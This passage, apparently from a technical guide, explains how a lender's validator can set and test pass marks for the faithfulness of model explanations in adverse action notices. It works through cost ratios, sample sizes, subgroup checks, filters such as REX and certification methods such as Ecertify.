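- **Internal:** the panel's estimates are consistent, and another panel would probably reach a similar number.
- **External:** the result fits other information, such as how well people who barely passed do at work.

The three panellists' pass marks of 80%, 72% and 76% average 76%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Another panel could easily have arrived at 74% or 78%, so the validator shouldn't treat a result of 75% as a clear failure of the explainer. She could get external evidence for the pass mark by finding an explainer that scores about 76% and showing the panel the wrong notices it produces. If the panellists find those notices unacceptable, the pass mark doesn't match their description.

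The lawyer might well object, because 76% leaves almost one notice in four with the wrong main reason. Regulation B requires accurate reasons and does not specify a tolerable error rate. The lender could use such an explainer only if it could identify each doubtful explanation and handle that case another way.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A lender that decides case by case whether to show an explanation can make two mistakes. It can show a bad explanation, at a cost of C1, or withhold a good one, at a cost of C2. An adverse action notice must give the applicant reasons, so withholding the explanation could mean handing the whole decision to a loan officer, who gives her own reasons. C2 would then be mostly the cost of her time.

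Let p be the probability that an explanation is faithful enough. Showing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and withholding it has an expected cost of p × C2. Showing it is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, or p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If showing a bad explanation is four times as harmful as withholding a good one, the lender should show an explanation only when p is above 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so the lender doesn't have to put a dollar value on either.

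This 0.8 is a probability, which the validator has to convert to a faithfulness score. To do that, she needs cases where she knows both the score and whether the explanation was faithful enough. Known-answer tests provide these cases. Suppose her explainer writes 1,000 notices on test models that resemble the lender's, and she counts how many meet her definition of faithful enough.

| Normalised score | Notices | Faithful enough | Share | Cost of showing them all | Cost of withholding them all |
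|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 640 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 220 | 45 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 240 | 90 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 250 | 205 | 82% | 180 | 205 |
| 0.8 and above | 300 | 285 | 95% | 60 | 285 |

The share of notices that are faithful enough first exceeds 80% in the band that starts at 0.7, so 0.7 is the pass mark. A notice that scores 0.55 would go to a loan officer, because fewer than half of the notices in its band are faithful enough.

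She has to look at each band separately, because high-scoring notices can raise the overall percentage enough to hide a weak band. The 150 notices that score between 0.6 and 0.7 cost 240 to show and only 90 to withhold. A pass mark of 0.6 might also seem to meet the requirement, though, because 580 of the 700 notices that score at least 0.6 (83%) are faithful enough.

People will disagree about the costs, but they may not need to settle the argument. In this example, 0.7 is the best of the possible pass marks if a bad notice costs between 1.5 and about 4.5 times as much as a manual review. A manager who thinks it costs twice as much and a lawyer who thinks it costs four times as much would choose the same pass mark. If the lawyer thought it cost ten times as much, the lawyer's pass mark would rise to 0.8.

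The calculation is more sensitive to how common bad explanations are. About two-thirds of the test notices were faithful enough. If only half of the notices from the lender's real model are, and good and bad explanations each get the same spread of scores as before, the share of faithful enough notices among those scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 drops from 82% to 70%. The pass mark then has to rise to 0.8. A validator who tests only on simple models, where explainers make few mistakes, will therefore set the pass mark too low.

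The applicant bears most of the harm from a wrong reason, while the lender pays for the loan officer's time, so a lender that considers only its own expenses will choose too low a ratio. Even with a fair ratio, 60 of the 550 notices that pass in this example are not faithful enough. The lender can use the ratio to explain why it chose 0.7, but that doesn't make those 60 notices accurate, which Regulation B requires them to be.

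### How less faithful explanations affect people

The harm from showing a bad explanation depends on how it affects the reader. Experiments could give the validator evidence about that harm. They might even reveal a level of faithfulness below which people would be better off with no explanation.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closest to looking for such a level. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line had similar bumps, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to know where to look. For some participants the highlight covered the right stretch exactly, and for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After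 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new graphs, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues set a margin in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial. The margin was a loss of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 graphs. They could rule out a loss that large for the step from 70% to 55%, but not for the step from 100% to 85%, where the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 85% is good enough.

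They interpret the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, but a steady decline would look much the same. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps (0.066 and 0.081), and at 70% it was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall further. The percentages measure overlap with a known answer, so the results for the 55% group can't be used to judge a faithfulness correlation of 0.55.

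Participants differed more than the averages suggest. With a fully correct highlight, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many others did little better than guessing. With the 70% and 55% highlights, nobody got more than 15 right. The less accurate highlights seem to have prevented some people from understanding the AI at all, and made no difference to those who wouldn't have understood it anyway. So a validator who looks only at the average loss of accuracy can underestimate the harm to readers who would have used the explanation well.

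Participants often didn't notice that they hadn't understood. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and in the 55% group, 37% did, compared with 59% in the group with correct highlights. A lender therefore can't expect applicants to complain about a misleading notice, so few complaints are weak evidence that its pass mark is high enough.

Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the worst highlights were harmful or merely useless. Baer and colleagues also review three experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones and measured how well people did a task with an AI's help. Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for architectural styles, and people still did worse when they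 later worked without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues had similar results with logic puzzles. These experiments show that clearly wrong explanations can harm decisions, but they can't locate a threshold because they tested only correct and wrong explanations, with nothing in between.

Another possibility is to show users the faithfulness score and let them judge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people take such a score into account. Its "F-score" is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation, used as a simple model, gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model. The researchers asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to rate image classifiers from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and came with an invented F-score that was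 very low or very high, such as 0.05 or 0.95. The images were chest X-rays and butterflies, and the researchers taught some participants to tell the butterflies apart.

People who knew the subject based their ratings mostly on whether the highlighted part was the relevant one. When it was, their ratings were 0.95 to 1.81 points higher, and all eight comparisons were statistically significant. A high F-score did not significantly change their ratings. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons for laypeople was significant. In one X-ray comparison, the F-score changed doctors' ratings more than students' (0.82 and 0.32 points), but neither result was significant.

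The invented scores were all extreme, so the study can't show how people would react to a score like 0.55. But if doctors largely disregard the difference between 0.05 and 0.95, printing a score next to an explanation can't replace a pass mark. The validator has to stop unfaithful explanations before an expert sees them, because the expert is likely to accept one that seems plausible.

People's preferences are not a reliable way to identify faithful explanations either. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of image explanations and trained a program to predict them. For each image, they then chose the explanation that the program predicted people would like best. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 for all explainers. Kazmierczak and colleagues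 reasonably take this as evidence that explanations can become more appealing without becoming less faithful. But the gain was only about 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1, so choosing by appeal did almost nothing for faithfulness. More broadly, Biessmann and Refiano compared automatic metrics with experiments on people in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) and found that the metrics did not represent what mattered to the people.

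None of these studies identifies a faithfulness score below which explanations do harm. To find one, researchers would need a group that sees no explanation, several groups that see explanations with different scores on the same metric, and a decision that can turn out well or badly. A lender could run a small version with its own notices by planting an error in a fictional applicant's record, giving volunteers notices of varying faithfulness or none at all, and counting how many find the error. It could then base C1 on the score at which a notice stops helping, which would be much better than guessing.

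### Degrees of faithfulness and a yes-or-no decision

Jacovi and Goldberg would object to sorting explainers into faithful and unfaithful, since they expect every explainer to fail a strict standard. They say researchers repeatedly show that a method is unfaithful by constructing a counterexample. If every method has counterexamples, finding one doesn't help anyone choose between methods. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. Evaluators could establish which models and tasks a method is faithful enough for, or which inputs it is faithful enough for, down to a single case.

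A lender has to decide whether to use an explainer for its notices, so at some point it must turn any graded faithfulness score into a yes or a no. Jacovi and Goldberg's phrase "sufficiently faithful" implies a threshold, though they leave open how to set it.

The two views conflict less than they seem, because measuring and deciding are separate steps. Jacovi and Goldberg reject a binary measurement in which a single counterexample fails a method. A validator who applies a pass mark makes a binary decision, but she bases it on a graded measurement and tolerates some error. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose grading by input, which gives her more options than approving or rejecting an explainer outright. She might approve it for applicants with long credit histories and send the rest to loan officers, or apply the pass mark to each notice separately.

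When a pass mark is based on costs, treating scores of 0.69 and 0.71 differently, and 0.71 and 0.99 alike, is less arbitrary than it looks, because a wrong decision near the mark adds little expected cost. Suppose showing an unfaithful explanation costs 4 and withholding a faithful one costs 1. If an explanation has an 80% chance of being faithful enough, the expected cost is 0.8 whether the lender shows it or withholds it. At 82%, showing it costs 0.72 and withholding it 0.82, so the wrong decision adds only 0.10. At 99%, the costs are 0.04 and 0.99, so the wrong decision adds 0.95. A validator who has estimated the probabilities and costs reasonably well therefore doesn't need to defend her pass mark to the second decimal place. She can't justify a pass mark taken from a table of quality bands this way, because it isn't tied to the point where the two expected costs are equal.

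## Testing a set of explanations against the pass mark

Once the pass mark is set, the validator must decide whether to accept the explainer for the model as a whole, whether to accept it for each group of applicants, and whether to send a particular applicant their explanation. An explainer can pass overall but fail for one group, and even an explainer that passes for every group will still produce some bad explanations.

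Suppose a lender requires an average normalised score of at least 0.55 and allows at most 10% of explanations to score below 0.30. The validator draws 200 rejected applicants at random and scores their explanations. The scores average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 24 of them are below 0.30.

### The average passes and the tail fails

Another 200 applicants would have given a slightly different average, so she has to allow for chance variation. The standard error of the average is 0.25/√200, or 0.018. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from her average gives 0.59, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the average for all rejected applicants. This is above 0.55, so the explainer meets the first rule.

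Researchers often use the same kind of test to compare an explainer with a rival. *CASE* (2025) introduces an explainer for image classifiers and tests whether removing the regions that explainer marks lowers the model's confidence more, on average, than removing the regions a rival marks. The lender tests against its pass mark instead of a rival.

The sample breaks the second rule, because 24 of its 200 explanations (12%) scored below 0.30. This could be due to chance, since about one sample in five would contain 24 or more such scores even if exactly 10% of all the lender's explanations scored that low. But the lender has to show that it keeps the rule, and to show this with 95% confidence it needed 12 or fewer low scores in the sample. A count from 13 to 20 would have met the rule in the sample without establishing it for all applicants, so the validator should decide beforehand how to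 treat such a result.

The two rules give different results because high scores can make up for low ones in an average. If the 24 low scores average 0.15, the other 176 average 0.68, which is high enough for the whole set to pass on its average. Testing 10,000 applicants with the same spread of scores would raise the lower bound on the average to about 0.62, but 12% of applicants would still get poor explanations. The average describes the explainer's overall performance, but the share of low scores is needed to estimate how many people it is likely to mislead.

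Both calculations assume that she drew the applicants independently from the people who will receive notices. Two hundred applications from 50 people who each applied four times contain less information than 200 applications from different people.

### How many explanations to test

For a tail rule, she only has to count how many explanations reach a minimum score. If 95% of all explanations reach it, the chance that 59 chosen at random all do is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if she tests 59 and none fails, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the explainer's output would pass.

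A small test of this kind often rejects good explainers. The table shows how many explanations she needs to reach the same conclusion if she allows a few failures, and how often each of two explainers that are good enough to pass would pass.

| Failures allowed | Explanations needed | Chance of acceptance if 99% pass | Chance of acceptance if 97% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
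| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 37% |

She has to choose a row before the test. If she starts with 59, finds one failure and then adds 34 more, she gives a bad explainer two chances to pass.

Estimating the pass rate, rather than showing that it exceeds a limit, takes more data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n is 738. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many explanations. The usual normal approximation needs only about 385 in the worst case, and about 160 if the pass rate is near 88%. However, the approximation is less reliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

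### Measures that need repeated explanations

Some faithfulness measures can't be calculated from one explanation at a time. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two:

- **Consistency** is the probability that two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that a case gets the same prediction as another case whose explanation also applies to it, even if its own explanation is different. This is a separate quantity from the sufficiency metric in earlier sections, which keeps only the named features.

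In the paper's example, a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that it "contains a zebra". Sufficiency measures the share of all photographs with zebras that get that label, including one whose label the explainer attributed to a baobab tree instead.

To estimate consistency, the validator takes each case in her sample, finds the other cases with the same explanation, and records the share that got the same prediction. A case with a unique explanation scores 0. Suppose four of ten applicants get the explanation "late payments", and the model refuses three of them and approves one. Each refused applicant scores 2/3 and the approved one scores 0, for a total of 2. Four more get "high debt" and are all refused, which adds 4. The last two have unique explanations and add nothing, so the estimate is the average score, 6/10, or 0.6.

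Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

where p(π) is the share of cases that receive explanation π and q(π) is the share to which it applies. For consistency, the two are equal. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from explanations that are too rare to appear twice. If a lender's notices use 20 explanations equally often, 1,600 cases keep the typical error to 0.05. With 4,845 equally common explanations, the number of ways to choose four reasons from 20 factors, it takes about 15,000. The paper also gives a simpler rule that needs only the number of possible explanations, but for the first lender it asks for about 680,000 cases, so she should use the full formula if she can estimate how common each explanation is.

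If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can then look identical on any finite sample even when one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. In their experiments, an explainer that highlighted every word of a film review scored 0, although its true score was 1. SHAP values, which are rarely identical for two people, scored 0.02 on a census dataset and 0.95 after coarse rounding. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the score at 0.

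Consistency is also a weak test of attributions. SHAP has perfect consistency because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two applicants with the same values must have the same output. Shuffling each applicant's values among the features would leave the total unchanged, so the shuffled explanations would have perfect consistency too. These measures are better suited to explanations that are rules, such as "refused because the debt ratio is above 40%".

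### Groups that the average hides

The lender's 200 applicants might include 160 with long credit histories and 40 with short ones.

| | All | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Average score | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 95% lower bound on the average | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Scores below 0.30 | 24 (12%) | 8 (5%) | 16 (40%) |

The explainer meets both rules for applicants with long histories and fails both for the rest, so the validator can limit her approval to the first group. She has to name the groups before she sees the scores, because someone who tries dozens of ways to divide the applicants will eventually find a group that passes by luck.

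Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and applied four explainers. Their measure, fidelity, is how well a simple model built by the explainer reproduces the original model's predictions. They subtracted each group's fidelity from the overall average and took the largest difference.

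LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below average. The largest gap was for the neural network on the bar exam data, which had five racial groups. Overall fidelity was above 85% for every model, so someone who saw only the average would have had little reason to check each group.

Comparing a group with the average can also understate the problem. For the neural network on the income data, the worse-off sex was only 6.9 points below average, but the two sexes were 20.6 points apart. These figures imply that the worse-off group made up about two-thirds of the data and so lowered the average. A validator should therefore also compare the groups with each other.

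SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, again because its values add up to the output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, as a notice with four reasons would. They also tried to repair LIME by fitting its linear model twice, with extra weight the second time on the cases it had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets but didn't close them.

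Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared the quality of explanations for two groups in each of three datasets, using six explainers, two kinds of model and five measures of quality. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference, when chance would produce about eight. On the measure that adds noise to the features outside the top five, 11 of 36 comparisons were significant, seven of them for neural networks. Of the combinations of explainer, model and dataset that showed any significant difference, half showed it on only one measure, so groups that score equally on one measure can score differently on another.

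These results are only suggestive. Each comparison used five averages per group, taken from five random splits of the same dataset. With so few averages, the smallest p-value the test can normally produce is 0.008, so no comparison would remain significant after correcting for all 162. The test could also have missed small differences.

A validator can get firmer results by sampling enough people from each group. If she samples 40 applicants from a group and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, they need to average about 0.62 for her to conclude that the group meets a pass mark of 0.55. If all 40 pass a tail rule, she can claim only that at least 93% of the group would pass. She could instead sample at least 59 people from every group, however small, and then weight the groups by their real size to get the overall average.

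Even when scores are equal across groups, some groups may benefit more than others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that groups may differ in their ability to understand and act on explanations of the same quality.

### Accepting or withholding one explanation

The lender can also use the 200 scores to predict the next applicant's score. If she comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 positions before, between and after the sorted scores, so it has a 20/201 chance, just under 10%, of falling below the 20th lowest. Conformal methods use this idea to give guarantees without assuming a bell curve. Since 24 of the scores are below 0.30, the 20th lowest is also below 0.30, and the lender can't promise that nine in ten new explanations will score at least 0.30. Such a promise would also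 hold only on average over all applicants, and it would be badly wrong for those with short credit histories.

An explainer can enlarge a doubtful explanation instead of withholding it. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that lets users set a confidence level for fidelity, and a higher level gives a larger highlighted area. A lender can't add as much to an explanation, because a notice with ten reasons would help few applicants.

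REX, a system from Stradiotti and colleagues, uses a trained classifier to spot low-quality explanations and withholds them. The classifier receives the attributions and their measured faithfulness and stability (how similar the attributions are when the explainer runs again). Stradiotti and colleagues measured how often the classifier ranked a random good explanation above a random bad one, where guessing would give 0.5.

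| Method of ranking explanations | Sleep stages | Census income | Human ratings of football explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| The model's confidence in its prediction | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the case to the training data | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

REX ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the five datasets with simulated ratings. The model's confidence was a poor guide to whether an explanation was good. On the sleep data it was worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident when the explanation was bad. A lender therefore can't assume that a confident refusal comes with a reliable explanation.

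REX had an advantage in the simulated tests because the researchers derived two of the three quality labels from the same faithfulness and stability scores it received as inputs. The human ratings are a harder test, and REX's 0.64 on them is well short of reliable. The ratings also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a lender that wants to filter for faithfulness should train the classifier on known-answer cases, or simply score each notice before sending it.

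After adding a filter, she has to test the explainer again on new applicants, counting only the explanations that get through. She should also report how many explanations the filter withholds, since the explainer could meet any pass mark if the filter withheld nearly everything.

### How far an explanation can be trusted

A lender may want to know whether an applicant's explanation would still hold if her circumstances changed a little. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an input within which an explanation keeps a required fidelity. They use the explanation as a simple model and define its fidelity at any point as

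1 − |model's output − explanation's prediction|

Their algorithm, Ecertify, works as follows:

1. Choose a minimum fidelity, such as 0.75, and a starting width for the box.
2. Run the model on many points in the box and compare each output with the explanation's prediction.
3. If every point meets the minimum, try a larger box. If one fails, try a width halfway back to the last box that passed.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds and report the largest box that passed.

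The algorithm can sample points uniformly at random or concentrate on areas where fidelity already looks low. With uniform sampling of Q points, the chance that the worst fidelity it finds is within ε of the true worst is at least 1 − e^(−QF), where F is the share of the box with fidelity that close to the worst. For 95% confidence, it needs 300 points if F is 1% and 30,000 if F is 0.01%. Nobody knows F beforehand, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled points.

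For an artificial model with ten features, the correct box extended 0.1 in each direction. Uniform sampling gave 0.06 with ten points per round, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 10,000. Sampling that concentrates on weak areas gave 0.142 with ten points, so it certified a box that was too large. Dhurandhar and colleagues warn that any single result can be wrong and recommend averaging several runs or using more points.

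They also tested LIME and SHAP on HELOC, the dataset of credit applicants. LIME's boxes were usually larger, but its explanations were sometimes less accurate for the applicant being explained. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at her own data, so it had no box, while SHAP had one. A lender that has to explain one refusal cares more about accuracy for that applicant than about the size of the box.

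Large boxes would let a lender reuse one explanation for several similar applicants, and Dhurandhar and colleagues found that this could save 80% of LIME's model runs. But reuse would be risky for adverse action notices. Applicants inside a box shared on average 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside. About one reason in seven in a reused explanation would therefore differ from the one LIME would have given.

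A fidelity of 0.75 also allows the predicted probability to be off by 0.25, which is enough to turn a refusal into an approval. Even without such errors, the certificate covers only the explanation's predictions, and when two features are correlated, explanations with very different attributions can give the same predictions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds that an explanation can be faithful on average over a neighbourhood but wrong for the inputs that share the values of the features it names, which are the inputs its reader has in mind.

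### Combining several metrics

If readers will rely on two of an explainer's claims, the explainer has to meet the pass mark for each. Averaging scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.6, which passes a mark of 0.55 even though one of the claims is probably false. Averaging makes more sense when the scores come from slightly different tests of the same claim, such as tests on several random samples.

Requiring an explainer to pass every test doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad one. If an explainer truly falls short on one of five tests, it can be accepted only by passing that test by luck, which has at most a 5% chance at the 95% confidence level. But the requirement does make good explainers more likely to be rejected. One with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all, so the validator needs larger samples. The same reasoning applies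 when an explainer has to pass for every group.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, which certifies explanations only under conditions where a lower bound on faithfulness is above one threshold and an upper bound on instability is below another. The bounds come from conformal methods, so the rule allows for sampling error in both measures.

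When a rule combines several tests, the strictest one can cause most of the rejections. In the simulated tests of REX, faithfulness and stability could each reject at most 10% of explanations, but 60% of those for the sleep data counted as low quality, so at least 40% must have failed on plausibility alone. A validator should report the result of each test separately, so that a manager can see whether the rejected explanations were unfaithful or merely unconvincing.

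### When to test again

The validator has to repeat the test whenever the model, the explainer, the explainer's settings or the replacement values change. If the model or the replacement values have changed, the validator also has to measure the floor and ceiling again.

Even if none of these change, a shift in the mix of applicants can change the verdict. If applicants with short credit histories grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the average score would fall from 0.62 to 0.53, below the pass mark. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect when they divided census data into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of the four explainers they compared, the rule-based Anchors was the most consistent on one population and SHAP on the other. They advise checking an explainer on the population it will serve before using it.

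To see whether an update has made explanations worse, she can score them for the same 200 applicants before and after. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.10, an average fall of more than 0.012 is significant. With a separate sample for each version, the fall would have to exceed 0.041 to be significant. The new version still has to meet the original pass mark on applicants not used to tune it.

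A vendor should resubmit a failed explainer only after making a documented change to it. If an explainer has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck and the vendor resubmits it unchanged every month, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year.

### The validation record

The record should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the test and reach the same verdict. Along with the settings fixed before the test, it needs:

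- **The scope of the approval:** the kind of notice and the groups the approval covers. In the example, this is applicants with long credit histories.
- **The rules and the reasons for them:** the claim that the metric tests, each pass mark, the required confidence, and who judged the harm from a wrong explanation.
- **The sample:** who was eligible, how she chose the applicants, how many came from each group, and whether anyone had used their data to tune the explainer.
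- **The results for each rule and group:** the score or count, its confidence bound, the floor and ceiling, and any cases she left out. The individual scores should be on file, because an average can't be used to check a tail rule.
- **The worst explanations:** the 24 low scorers, with what she found when she examined them. If most involve the same factor, the developers may be able to fix the problem.
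- **Every attempt:** failed tests and earlier versions as well as the one that passed.
- **The conditions of use:** which applicants go to a loan officer, the score below which the lender withholds an explanation, and how often that happens.
- **The next test:** a date, the changes that would bring it forward, and the name of the person who can suspend the explainer if it fails.
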